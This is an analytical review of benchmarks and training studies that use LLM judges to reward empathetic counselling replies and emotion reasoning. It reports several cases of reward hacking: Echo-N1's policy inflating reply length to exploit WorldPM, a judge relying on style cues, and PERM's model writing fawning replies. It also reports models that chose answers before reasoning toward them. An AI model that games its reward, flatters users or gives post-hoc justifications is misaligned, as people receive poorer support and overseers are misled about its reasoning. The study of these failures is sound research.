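Even a perfect judge of replies would miss reasoning errors that don't lead to a poor reply. Suppose that 20 of 100 outputs contain a wrong emotion step, but only 5 of those 20 lead to a poor reply. A judge that identified every poor reply would catch at most 5 of the 20 errors, a wrong-step recall of 25%. The other 15 outputs would receive the same reward as outputs with correct reasoning. A correct reading of the seeker could also lead to an awkward reply, and a low score would then discourage good reasoning.

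A model can agree with experts about finished replies and still miss most errors in reasoning about emotions, as GPT-4o did. In Kumar and colleagues' supplementary comparison, it agreed with experts at 0.88 on whether a reply explored the seeker's experiences and at 0.70 on how much emotional support it gave. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check reasoning steps, it caught only about 4% of the wrong emotion steps. The two studies used different conversations and measures, so the size of the gap means little, but a developer could not have predicted the second result from the first.

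## Tests in which the better counselling reply is known

Ratings of finished replies depend on which experts give them. Researchers can avoid this problem by pairing a reply they already accept as good with one that contains a flaw they chose, then counting how often a judge prefers the good reply. The test needs no rating scale, and the flaw can be subtle. In the birthday example, the good reply might ask how the seeker spent the day, while the flawed one warmly praises them for not minding. Researchers can also measure how well judges detect each kind of flaw.

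### The PRMB benchmark

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Its 118 cases, each with six sessions, come from textbooks, the American Psychological Association's website and a set of simulated therapies. At 13,893 points in these cases, a judge reads a summary of earlier sessions, a summary of the current one and the latest exchanges, then chooses the best next reply. The counsellor's original reply counts as the correct choice.

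Zhou and colleagues used ten language models to write the flawed replies. They prompted the models for flaws that only an expert would notice, based on 21 kinds of negative experience in therapy, such as feeling judged, not being listened to and losing hope. Vybíral, Ogles and colleagues (2023) identified these kinds in *Negative experiences in psychotherapy from clients’ perspective* by sorting 936 statements from 51 studies of therapy clients. Zhou and colleagues also removed replies that were much longer or shorter than the references, which makes length less useful as a clue to which reply is flawed.

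Three licensed CBT practitioners checked 200 pairs. They preferred the reference reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of the pairs, and at least two of the three preferred it in 96%. All three made the same choice in 84%. It follows that all three preferred the flawed reply in about eight pairs, so a few of the benchmark's labels are probably wrong. The best of the 16 judges preferred the reference reply in 86.5% of all the benchmark's pairs, close to the lowest practitioner's 86%.

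### From one flawed reply to four

In a harder version of the test, the judge compares the reference with four flawed replies and succeeds only if it puts the reference first. The table compares the results for six judges with two predictions based on their accuracy on pairs.

| Judge | Pairs | Sets of five | Predicted from independent errors | Predicted from one noisy score per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
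| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (trained) | 86.5% | 67.0% | 56% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (general) | 78.0% | 73.4% | 37% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini (general) | 83.7% | 62.7% | 49% | 62% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (trained) | 83.7% | 60.9% | 49% | 62% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (trained) | 73.1% | 45.6% | 28% | 45% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (general) | 65.1% | 40.0% | 18% | 35% |

All 16 judges did worse on sets than on pairs, by 23 percentage points on average, because a single mistake in four comparisons is enough to fail a set. If the mistakes were independent, a judge with accuracy *p* on pairs would pass *p*⁴ of the sets. For GPT-4o-mini that is 49%, but it passed 62.7%.

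The mistakes aren't independent, because all four comparisons involve the same reference. A judge that underrates the reference will probably rank several flawed replies above it at once. To allow for this, suppose that a judge gives each reply one score with normally distributed noise, and that references score *d* higher on average, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Its accuracy is then

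$$P_{\text{pair}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad P_{\text{set}} = \int \Phi(x)^4\, \varphi(x-d)\, dx$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below a given point. The first equation gives *d* from the judge's accuracy on pairs, and the second turns it into a prediction for sets.

This prediction is within about a point of the observed result for GPT-4o-mini and all three trained reward models in the table, so ordinary noise in the scores is enough to explain the fall for these four judges. Zhou and colleagues instead interpret the fall as a sign that judges can't keep their preferences consistent when several flawed replies compete. A similar fall occurs outside counselling. On *RMB*, the general benchmark whose design PRMB follows, GPT-4o dropped from 81.5% on pairs to 63.9% on sets when judging helpfulness (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues,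 2024).

The PRMB team didn't test practitioners on sets. By the same calculation, though, someone who chose the reference in 91% of pairs, the average for the three, would succeed on about 76% of sets. GPT-4o-mini's 62.7% is therefore closer to human performance than it first appears.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is the clear exception, losing less than five points. Its errors may be concentrated on certain references that it does not choose whatever the alternatives are. Alternatively, the sets may have helped it, since four of the five replies share a flawed origin and the reference may stand out.

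A judge's accuracy on sets of replies matters most when a developer uses it to select the best of several outputs. In GRPO, a judge that ranks the best output second still provides some useful signal.

### The harms that judges missed

On pairs, six of the strongest judges averaged 85.8% accuracy for flaws in the therapist's behaviour, such as judging or devaluing the client, and 79.4% for negative effects of treatment, such as worsening problems. The hardest categories on sets included increased problems after therapy, loss of motivation or hope, and unpleasant feelings during therapy. Accuracy on these was often below 65%, though the averages for the four broad groups of harm were only 65–68%. The paper's text and one of its figures are inconsistent about which group had the largest fall from pairs to sets, so the pair results are safer to rely on.

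Zhou and colleagues conclude that judges detect a therapist's immediate errors more easily than harm that builds up over time. But some of these harms are hard to put into one reply. For example, clients who reported increased problems had become much more depressed over a course of therapy, and a single reply can only make that more likely. Vybíral and colleagues also collected complaints about late arrivals, higher fees and badly handled endings. Some clients found therapy too structured and others not structured enough, so a reply that is flawed for one client may suit another. If the flawed reply contains little actual harm, a judge that fails to reject it isn't necessarily making a mistake.

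PRMB also gives the 21 categories almost equal weight, regardless of how often clients raise them. *Exploring negative experiences in psychotherapy using an NLP approach* sorted passages from online forums into the same four groups. Therapists' misbehaviour accounted for 23.7% and poor treatment fit for 12.2%, while 30.7% matched none of the original groups. So PRMB's average accuracy doesn't show how often a judge would catch the problems clients describe most.

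### Attempts to improve the judges by prompting

In PRMB, Zhou and colleagues tried four ways of improving general judges without training them. They added two worked examples to the prompt, had the judge refine its own verdict, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or retrieved reference material about CBT. The table shows the change in percentage points, first on pairs and then on sets.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
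|---|---|---|---|
| Two examples | −1.0 / −2.7 | −1.5 / −2.1 | −2.9 / −1.4 |
| Self-refinement | +1.0 / +0.2 | −1.6 / −1.1 | −17.1 / −19.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −0.9 / −4.8 | +0.2 / −5.3 | −14.9 / −14.7 |
| Retrieved material | +2.1 / +3.2 | +1.8 / +4.5 | +4.4 / +8.1 |

Only retrieval helped all three judges. Examples hurt all of them slightly, while self-refinement gave GPT-4o-mini a small gain. Step-by-step reasoning had little effect on the two larger judges' scores on pairs but lowered their scores on sets by about five points.

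The large losses for Llama-3.2-3B are weak evidence about reasoning in general. With self-refinement it scored 48.0% on pairs and 20.7% on sets of five, close to the 50% and 20% expected from random choice. A model this small may have stopped following the task or failed to give its verdict in a usable form.

One possible explanation for the larger judges' results is that reasoning adds no new information. If a judge lacks the information needed to explain why a reply is harmful in CBT, longer reasoning may only justify its initial judgment, while retrieved material can supply what is missing. This explanation fits the CAREBench results on models' own reasoning. But part of the gain from retrieval could come from overlap between the retrieved material and the textbooks that supplied some of the references, which could make those references easier to recognize.

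A judge can also notice an error and still give the wrong verdict. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in records of AI agents working with patient files. In nine of 40 reviewed cases where a judge wrongly rated a record safe, its explanation noted that a reported value contradicted the patient's file. More reasoning wouldn't fix these nine verdicts unless it also changed how the judge weighed the contradiction.

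The evidence against reasoning is limited. In RMB, step-by-step reasoning made little difference to larger judges but substantially improved one with 8 billion parameters. Its effect also varied between models in Kumar and colleagues' study. The three judges in the prompting experiment are small or old by current standards. PRMB's main comparison does include a model trained to reason before it answers, gpt-oss-20b, which scored only 75.0% on pairs and 48.6% on sets.

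### Authorship and other shortcuts

The references and the flawed replies have different authors, so a judge could choose correctly by recognizing a style rather than the planted flaw. The practitioners' agreement with the labels shows that the references are usually better, but not how a model identifies them.

GPT-4o-mini may have written many of PRMB's reference replies as well as some of the flawed ones, and then judged both. For its simulated cases, PRMB used the data set from *DiaCBT* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o-mini wrote the dialogues in that data set, and trained annotators and experts then selected and edited them. The source transcripts included only six complete courses of therapy. DiaCBT contains 108 cases, so it could account for most of PRMB's 118. A bias towards its own style could raise or lower GPT-4o-mini's score as a judge, depending on which replies it wrote.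 DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp also wrote flawed replies and served as a judge.

A cleaner test would compare replies that differ only in the flaw. Ghafouri copied each correct record and edited one detail, such as the dose of a drug, then changed the final answer to match where needed. Another 60 records had harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to check that judges weren't reacting to the editing itself. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines planted violations with paraphrases and format changes that should not affect the verdict. For counselling, the same model could write both replies, one with the flaw and one without.

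A lenient judge that would accept both replies if it saw each alone can still pick the better one from a pair, so high accuracy on pairs doesn't guarantee high wrong-step recall. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one model wrote 493 pairs of replies, each with one reply that satisfied a rubric and one that violated it. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, assessed every reply separately. It was right about both replies in 37.7% of pairs, wrong about both in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. It rejected 60% of the violating replies and 41% of the satisfying ones, so *r* − *f* was only 0.20.

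Ghafouri also had judges assess each record separately and reported the same difference, averaged over six judges. Given only the agent's final answer, the judges flagged 56% of correct records, and the difference was about zero for errors that left the answer unchanged. The overall difference rose to 0.75 when the judges were given the agent's actions, its reasoning and data from the patient's file. However, including the reasoning lowered the difference for misreported values by 0.18, perhaps because it made the false value seem credible. There is a similar risk in judging empathy-related reasoning, since the judge has to read a mistaken interpretation to assess it.

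PRMB shows judges only replies, but researchers could plant errors in reasoning steps too. For example, they could change "the seeker is hurt" to "the seeker feels neutral", leave the other steps and the reply unchanged, and have people confirm that the change is an error. Developers could then routinely test judges on pairs of original and altered reasoning. Planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than a policy model's own, so they can't replace a sample of those.

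### Links to later performance

To test whether PRMB scores predict how well a judge works in practice, Zhou and colleagues had four small models write 16 replies to each of a new set of counselling prompts, and then had each reward model pick the best. The researchers used BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, to compare the chosen replies with the counsellor's reference. The reward models' ranking on PRMB had a correlation of 0.70 with their ranking by similarity.

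This is weak evidence that PRMB predicts better counselling. Both measures favour reward models that give high scores to replies resembling the references, so they could agree even if those scores reflected only style. BERTScore may also give a low score to a good reply that takes a different approach. The general benchmark RewardBench 2 predicted the similarity ranking almost as well, with a correlation of 0.63. The reported significance levels imply that only about nine reward models were compared, too few to show which benchmark predicts the ranking better.

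The two benchmarks can nevertheless rank the same reward model very differently. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranked first in the results published in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) but 14th of 16 on PRMB. A developer who chose a counselling judge by its general benchmark score could therefore pick a poor one.

Selecting finished replies is also an easier test than training on the scores. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and performance when 113 reward models selected from finished answers. When they used 17 reward models in reinforcement learning, very low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but the decent and good reward models produced similar policy models. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they were built on a different base model from the policy model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026),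 which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of only 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. PRMB's correlation of 0.70 comes from selection alone, with no policy model trained on the judges' scores.

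## Training models on rewards given by a judge

Six studies from 2025 and 2026 used judges' scores to train models, not just to choose the best of several finished replies. All six report that the models improved at emotional support, companionship or reasoning about other people. This doesn't show that the judges were right, because other parts of the training may have caused the improvement, or the evaluation may have repeated the judge's mistakes.

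### What earns the reward

COMPEER rewards the reasoning most directly. Wang and colleagues give each of the three steps, the reply and the format a score of +1 or −1, and use the sum as the reward. The reply earns +1 if the judge finds it at least as good as a reference reply, and the format earns +1 if every part is present.

Late in training the replies became repetitive, so Wang and colleagues divided each total *r* by an amount that grows with repetition:

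$$\tilde{r} = \frac{r}{(1 + \tau s_{\text{group}})(1 + \tau s_{\text{history}})}$$

The two *s* terms are the output's average similarity to the other outputs in its group and to the conversation so far. The factor τ is close to 0 when outputs are short and close to 1 when they are long. If τ is 1, the reward for a fully correct output with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 falls from 5 to 1.85. The reward for an output with one wrong step but similarities of only 0.3 and 0.2 falls from 3 to 1.92, so the flawed output now ranks higher. Oddly, repetition improves the reward of a bad output whose total is negative, since dividing −3 by 2.7 gives −1.11.

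In *PERM*, which comes from a different group, Wang and colleagues have the policy model write an analysis of the seeker and then a reply. GPT-4o-mini gives the three scores described earlier, each from 1 to 5. The understanding score covers only the analysis, while the expression and reception scores cover only the reply. The main reward is the harmonic mean of all three, on a scale from 0 to 1. A fourth rating, for clarity, accuracy and flattery, can subtract up to 0.5 from it.

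The rubric for the analysis rewards depth as well as accuracy. Correctly naming the main emotion and its immediate cause earns a 3. A 5 requires connecting the event to the seeker's identity, values or existential needs. In the birthday example, "the seeker is hurt because their best friend forgot the day" would probably get a 3, while "the seeker fears that nobody would notice if they disappeared" might get a 5. The rubric requires the deeper account to be accurate too, but a judge couldn't check that from the message.

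One of *PERM*'s examples has this problem. The seeker writes that her baby is sleeping and the house is peaceful and quiet. GPT-4o added a scenario and a persona to her message, making her a stay-at-home mother enjoying a rare quiet moment. The trained model calls the moment "a little bittersweet", which Wang and colleagues present as recognition of her hidden fatigue. She may well be tired, but she didn't mention it in her message.

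*EmoLLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward on appraisal theory. The policy model writes down the facts and the seeker's needs, appraises the facts in light of those needs, infers an emotion from the appraisal and chooses a strategy. GPT-5-mini plays the seeker for up to eight turns and also acts as the judge. It scores how well the reply fits the facts and how coherent and well grounded the reasoning is, and deducts points for unnecessary reasoning.

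The policy model also predicts how its reply will change the seeker's needs, appraisal and emotions, and the judge scores that prediction. The reward is a weighted sum of all these scores, plus a term for how much the seeker's emotional state seems to improve over the conversation.

The judge uses the rubric to assess whether the predicted effect is plausible and consistent with the context and the strategy. The rubric doesn't require the judge to compare the prediction with the simulated seeker's next reply, even though it is available. A model that takes "it's fine" literally could predict that a cheerful reply will leave the seeker content. That prediction is consistent with the misreading, so a judge checking for coherence may accept both.

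Zhang and colleagues also prove that looking further ahead makes the estimate of a reply's value less short-sighted. Looking *n* steps ahead leaves an error of at most

$$\frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} R_{\max}$$

where *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward for one step and γ, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. The proof covers only the error from stopping early. It assumes that the steps ahead follow the true course of the conversation, whereas in training the model has to predict them. Zhang and colleagues found little benefit beyond three steps, which they attribute to errors building up in the predictions.

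*Kardia-R1* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) requires the policy model to write out its reasoning but hardly checks it. The model writes its understanding of the user, some further reasoning, one of 32 emotion labels and a reply. A third of the reward is for the format, and a third is for matching the reference label. The remaining third comes from Qwen3-8B, which rates the reply for relevance, fluency, empathy, consistency with a persona, and safety. The two passages of reasoning only have to appear between the right tags to get full credit.

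A rule that checks emotion labels against a reference takes little compute and is hard to exploit, but it accepts only one interpretation. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the reference label is "caring", but they praise the trained model for choosing "faithful", which the rule would mark wrong.

### How much the judge's scores contributed

A judge can miss most errors and still help with training. UnifiReward, the trained reward model that scores both the steps and the reply in COMPEER, misses almost two thirds of the wrong emotion steps even in its best version, but the policy model improved. On ESC-Eval, a test of emotional support conversations, Wang and colleagues report these scores:

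| Training | ESC-Eval score |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 77.37 |
| Separate reward models for steps and replies | 77.69 |
| UnifiReward for both | 79.70 |
| UnifiReward with redundancy weighting | 82.39 |

The separate reward models added only 0.32 points to supervised training, while UnifiReward added 2.33. UnifiReward also judges the emotion and strategy steps more accurately, so these results fit the idea that better judges train better models. But more than half of the total 5.02-point gain came from redundancy weighting, which doesn't check correctness.

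*PERM* provides the strongest evidence that scoring the reasoning helps. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with one score removed at a time. They tested the resulting models on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence that a language model grades from 0 to 100.

| Reward | EQ-Bench3 score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 60.1 |
| General reward model | 62.3 |
| *PERM* | 66.6 |
| *PERM* without the score for the analysis | 62.3 |
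| *PERM* without the score for expression | 66.2 |
| *PERM* without the score for reception | 65.6 |
| *PERM* without the quality penalty | 64.9 |

Removing the score for the analysis lowered performance by 4.3 points, much more than removing either score for the reply. Without it, *PERM* did no better than a general reward model. However, *PERM*'s rubric for the analysis rewards "depth of insight", which is also one of the qualities EQ-Bench3 measures. A judge that favoured deep-sounding analyses regardless of their accuracy might produce a similar result. The gains were smaller for models that scored higher before training. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 53.8 to 63.3, but Qwen3-4B only from 83.1 to 85.7.

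In EmoLLM, both the appraisal structure and the reward for the predicted effect seemed to help. On scenarios from the data set EmpatheticDialogues, the share of conversations that reached a satisfactory emotional resolution rose from 88.7% to 92.1%. The share was 86.4% without the appraisal structure and 87.2% without the reward for predicted effects. The test used only 100 scenarios from each data set, so these differences amount to a few conversations. Zhang and colleagues also used *PERM*'s method to train a model, which reached 91.8% in the same test. EmoLLM's more elaborate reward therefore made little difference to this measure, although its replies were rated higher for empathy, at 4.92 out of 5 compared with 4.28.

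In Kardia-R1, supervised training produced nearly all of the improvement in emotion-label accuracy and empathy. For Qwen2.5-7B, it raised accuracy from 9.5% to 66.4%, and reinforcement learning added 0.1 percentage points. Supervised training raised the empathy rating from 2.59 to 3.74, and reinforcement learning raised it to 3.79. Reinforcement learning had a larger effect on persona consistency, which it raised from 4.39 to 4.64.

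The results for Gemma-2B, a smaller model, show that a rating of replies can reveal little about the reasoning. GPT-5-mini rated the replies on a five-point scale.

| Training of Gemma-2B | Correct emotion labels | Relevance | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 2.46 | 2.30 | 4.43 |
| Supervised | 64.1% | 3.61 | 3.65 | 4.58 |
| Supervised, then Kardia-R1's reward | 64.3% | 3.58 | 3.68 | 4.53 |
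| Supervised, then a general reward model | 43.2% | 3.58 | 3.66 | 4.52 |

The last two models got almost identical ratings for their replies, but the second was 21 points less accurate at choosing the emotion label, which a developer who looked only at the replies would have missed. The decline is sometimes visible in the reply ratings too. When Yuan and colleagues trained three other models with the general reward model, both their empathy ratings and their label accuracy fell. The cause is unclear, because the general reward model may also have replaced the reward for correct labels.

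That reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked near the bottom on PRMB. *PERM* also used a Skywork-Reward-V2 model in its comparison. Outperforming such a judge is a fairly low standard for a reward designed for empathy.

### Judges that tested well and trained badly

The clearest evidence that a judge's test accuracy can mislead comes from *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which trained a companion chatbot of the same name on the sum of two trained judges' rewards. One judge rewards replies that are more empathetic than a reference reply, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and rated as average. The other rewards replies that sound as if a person wrote them. Neither judge scores any reasoning by the chatbot.

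Zhang and colleagues tested the empathy judges on two sets of paired replies. The familiar set came from the same annotators as the training data, and the unfamiliar set contained replies from another model, Kimi-K2.

| Judge | Familiar pairs | Unfamiliar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 77.7% | 56.6% |
| Echo-N1's 32B judge | 93.3% | 69.0% |
| Echo-N1's 8B judge | 83.2% | 53.5% |
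| WorldPM, a 72B reward model | 98.0% | 78.3% |

The trained 32B judge did better than Gemini on familiar pairs but much worse on unfamiliar ones. The result on unfamiliar pairs is the better guide to training, because the policy model's replies keep changing and soon differ from those the judge learned from. Gemini may have had an advantage on the familiar pairs, since it had written and graded candidate replies for the judge's training data before annotators checked them. Zhang and colleagues didn't use Gemini as the reward judge because it needed a prompt of several thousand tokens for each verdict, which would have been too slow and expensive.

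The figures for WorldPM aren't comparable with the others. WorldPM scores each reply separately, so it only has to rank a pair correctly once. The other judges had to choose the better reply in both orders, which random choice would achieve a quarter of the time. A judge that is right in both orders for 69% of pairs could be right in 69% to 84.5% of single comparisons, so WorldPM's 78.3% may be better or worse than that judge's accuracy on single comparisons.

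Within a few training steps, the policy model began exploiting WorldPM by writing longer replies, which earned higher rewards. The replies kept growing until they reached the maximum length. The better replies in WorldPM's training pairs were usually longer, and WorldPM had apparently learned to prefer length itself. Having WorldPM compare each reply with a reference delayed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000, and using an all-or-nothing reward also delayed it. With the trained empathy judge, the reward rose steadily and reply length didn't grow uncontrollably, even though this judge had been less accurate than WorldPM on familiar pairs.

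Something similar happened with the judges of human-sounding language. One version read only the reply and identified its source correctly in 90.8% of ordinary cases and 90.6% of deliberately difficult ones. Another version also read the conversation and scored 89.5% and 31.3%. A developer choosing by these scores would take the first judge, but the policy model trained with it learned to write natural sentences that ignored the logic of the conversation. The test didn't cover that failure, and Zhang and colleagues could use only the second judge for training.

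Zhang and colleagues also found that the empathy judge itself can learn to give the right verdict for the wrong reason, just as policy models can with their answers. They normally multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for the quality of the judge's reasoning, so a lucky guess earned little. When they rewarded the verdict alone, the judge began to rely on features of style. The reward quickly levelled off, while accuracy on held-out examples fell.

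*PERM* had a milder problem of this kind. When Wang and colleagues weakened or removed the quality penalty, the policy model began to write fawning replies, and the empathy reward kept rising while the quality score fell. In the final test, removing the penalty raised the model's warmth from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20 but lowered its overall score. GPT-4o-mini gave both the empathy scores and the quality score, so the same judge could detect flattery when scoring quality but reward it when scoring empathy.

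### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Multiple-choice questions about social situations have an answer key, so researchers can score a trained model's answers without a judge. *Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses such questions to test whether rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer helps. It divides the reasoning into four stages: noticing the social cues, interpreting them, identifying the people's goals, and choosing a response. The second stage is closest to the emotion step in the birthday example.

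GPT-4o judges whether the reasoning follows the four stages. A trained 4-billion-parameter reward model judges the content of the stages, and is meant to penalize missed cues, wrong ideas about mental states and misidentified goals. The policy model also earns a reward for a correct answer. This reward counts most early in training, and the reasoning scores gain weight later. The total is multiplied by scores for format and length, so badly formatted or very long outputs earn little even if correct.

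The content model learned from pairs of reasoning passages. OpenAI's o3 wrote a reference explanation for each question, and GPT-5 scored other passages against it. In many pairs the worse passage reached the right answer with poor reasoning, so the content model learned to judge the reasoning as well as the answer. The content model agreed with experts on 87.5% of 200 pairs.

A weakness of the reference explanations is that o3 wrote them after Wu and colleagues had given it the correct answers. On its own, o3 answers only 59% of these questions correctly, compared with 89% for people. Some of its explanations may therefore be justifications invented after the fact, which the reward is supposed to discourage.

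The table shows accuracy on eight social reasoning tests and on one of them, EmoBench, which covers emotional intelligence.

| Reward | 4B, average | 4B, EmoBench | 8B, average | 8B, EmoBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 53.1% | 58.8% | 59.2% |
| Correct answers only | 63.3% | 64.2% | 70.0% | 69.7% |
| All rewards except content | 65.2% | 62.5% | 70.2% | 67.8% |
| All rewards | 68.8% | 68.0% | 72.7% | 70.1% |

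Rewarding correct answers alone produced about half of the average gain for the smaller model and about four fifths for the larger one. For the larger model, the rewards for reasoning improved the EmoBench result by only 0.4 points. The comparisons between rewards also need caution because, in the detailed results for one test, the 4B and 8B models trained without the structure reward have identical scores in all six categories, which is probably a copying error.

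Wu and colleagues also had people check the reasoning at each stage for 80 questions. Strong models that Wu and colleagues had not trained identified the relevant cues in more than 80% of cases, but were almost 25 points less accurate at interpreting them. The model trained only on correct answers was often more accurate in its final answers than in the reasoning before them. It also tended to mention the answer options while still describing the story, which suggests that it selected an option first and then produced reasons for it.

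When Wu and colleagues removed the content reward, correct interpretations fell from 77.5% to 71.3% and correct goals from 75.0% to 68.8%. Each drop is five of the 80 questions, so both could easily be due to chance. The gap between noticing cues and interpreting them is much larger and more convincing.

One of the paper's examples shows that right answers with wrong reasoning can still occur under the full reward. Isabella loves rainforests and wildlife, while her mother prefers museums. Isabella invites someone called Ethan on a trip, and the question is where they are most likely to go. The story doesn't mention what Ethan likes, yet the answer key lists a museum as the correct answer.

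DeepSeek-R1 chose the rainforest and got no credit. The trained model chose the museum because it thought Isabella would compromise with her mother's taste, although her mother isn't part of the trip. Wu and colleagues present this as an example of human-like reasoning. In another question from the same benchmark, a lawyer invites a painter to an event, and the correct answer is an art gallery, which makes sense because the painter is the guest. The trained model may just have learned that the correct answer in such stories follows the other person's preference.

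A process reward can't fully correct for a faulty answer key if the reference explanations have to justify the key's answers. Emotional support has no answer key, so the judge's standard for a correct reading has even more influence.

### Who measured the improvement

An evaluation is circular if it depends on the same judgments that produced the reward. Suppose training raises the true quality of a model's replies by 0.1 points and also makes them warmer, and the reward judge gives 0.3 points too many for the extra warmth. An evaluator with the same bias will report an improvement of 0.4 points, of which only 0.1 is real. Using a different model as the evaluator helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the reward judge's.

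EmoLLM's evaluation is among the most circular. GPT-5-mini wrote the examples for supervised training, gave the rewards and played the seeker during training. Zhang and colleagues then tested the trained model with the same simulated seeker, and a language model scored the results. In Kardia-R1, the reward came from Qwen3-8B and the final ratings from GPT-5-mini, but both used the same five criteria. Wang and colleagues tested COMPEER partly on SAGE, where one language model both plays the seeker and scores the conversation.

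For Echo-N1, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reference replies and later judged the trained model. Echo-N1 met the success criteria in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, compared with none for the untrained Qwen3-32B. In direct comparisons of single replies, Gemini preferred Echo-N1 to the untrained model 79.9% of the time and to the version with only supervised training 65.9% of the time. It also preferred the untrained model to the supervised version 64.8% of the time. If these choices reflected a single scale of quality, Echo-N1 should have beaten the supervised version by a larger margin than it beat the untrained model. Gemini's choices probably also depended on something else, such as a style that Echo-N1 and the supervised version share.

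Three of the systems have human evaluations, which only partly support the claimed improvements. For *PERM*, Wang and colleagues asked 68 people to compare replies in 80 scenarios without knowing which model had written them. On EQ-Bench3 scenarios, participants preferred *PERM* to the general reward model in 66.7% of comparisons for empathy and 72.2% for how well the reply resolved the situation.

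The result for empathy was different on EmpatheticDialogues, the data set that supplied the training examples. Participants chose which reply better grasped the user's emotions and tried to take care of them, the part of the study closest to what *PERM*'s reward for understanding should improve. They chose *PERM* over the general reward model 50.0% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points, and over the untrained model 62.5% of the time.

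In a small blind comparison, evaluators from Zhang and colleagues' own team ranked conversations from EmoLLM and two other models in 100 scenarios. EmoLLM came first on all four data sets, with an average rank of about 1.5. This agrees with the automatic scores, but for the other two models, the human ranking contradicts the automatic score for the seeker's emotional state at the end of the conversation. In the table, a lower rank and a higher emotional score are better.

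| Data set | Human rank, untrained | Human rank, supervised | Emotional score, untrained | Emotional score, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues | 2.52 | 2.01 | 4.58 | 4.39 |
| MSDialog (technical support) | 2.48 | 2.06 | 4.13 | 3.97 |
| MedDialog (medical advice) | 2.57 | 2.00 | 3.95 | 3.91 |
| Comments on research papers | 2.44 | 2.08 | 3.79 | 3.73 |

People preferred the supervised model on every data set, but the untrained model got the higher automatic emotional score each time. People also considered coherence and how well the conversation fitted the context, which the score did not measure. Still, a developer who relied on the emotional score would have concluded that supervised training made the model worse.

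Three psychology experts compared Kardia-R1's replies with those of GPT-4o and PsyLLM, a counselling model, in 160 cases. They preferred Kardia-R1, especially for empathy and relevance. This is good evidence for the system as a whole but not for its reward, because Yuan and colleagues didn't include the version with only supervised training, which had nearly the same automatic ratings. The evaluation also wasn't entirely human, because a language model made the final decision when the experts couldn't agree after discussion.

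All three groups of evaluators judged replies or conversations, so their preferences don't show whether the models had become better at identifying what the seeker felt.

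## Rewards that do not ask a judge whether the reasoning is correct

Developers can reward a result that correct reasoning should produce, such as a seeker who feels better, a right answer or an accurate prediction, instead of asking a judge whether a reasoning step is correct. Each of these rewards leaves part of the reasoning unchecked, and several still rely on a language model to make the important judgement at another point.

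### A simulated seeker's mood

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RLVER*, trained a support model on the mood of a simulated seeker. They used SAGE, a simulator that Zhang, Ma and colleagues introduced in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025). A language model plays a character with a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting sincere praise. After each reply from the supporter, the simulator takes three steps:

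1. It reasons through a fixed series of questions about how the reply would affect this character.
2. It writes the character's private thoughts and updates a mood score between 0 and 100.
3. It writes the character's next message to fit the new mood, the persona and the hidden intention.

The conversation lasts up to 10 turns, and the reward is the final mood score divided by 100. In some versions the policy model writes down its thinking before each reply. The thinking has to appear between the right tags, but nothing checks its content.

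The best version raised Qwen2.5-7B from 13.3 to 79.2 on SAGE's test scenarios, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4. The same training without written thinking reached only 61.7, so thinking helped even though nobody assessed it. However, DeepSeek-V3 played the seeker in both training and testing. When the simulated users wanted everyday chat instead of support, the trained model scored 62.1 and Gemini scored 83.3. Much of the improvement may therefore be specific to the kind of conversation used in training.

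Wang and colleagues call the mood score verifiable and deterministic because the simulator derives it through set reasoning steps. But a repeatable score can still be wrong, as when a judge accepts every answer. A language model still estimates how the reply would make the character feel, and its estimate depends on the character's temperament. The best model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 when the simulated seekers were more reserved and harder to please. Neither score is necessarily wrong, since real people differ in this way too, but a program that checks arithmetic would always give the same answer the same mark.

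To test the simulator, Zhang and colleagues asked four people whether a character's mood should rise or fall at 100 points in conversations. The simulator agreed with them 85.3% of the time, while they agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the score usually moves in a sensible direction, but the reward also depends on how far it moves, which the four people weren't asked to judge. They also judged invented characters, using the same descriptions the simulator had, so the test can't show how real seekers would react. The mood score also correlated at 0.82 with a questionnaire about the quality of the relationship. That is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek-V3 completed the questionnaire using thoughts it had itself written for the characters.

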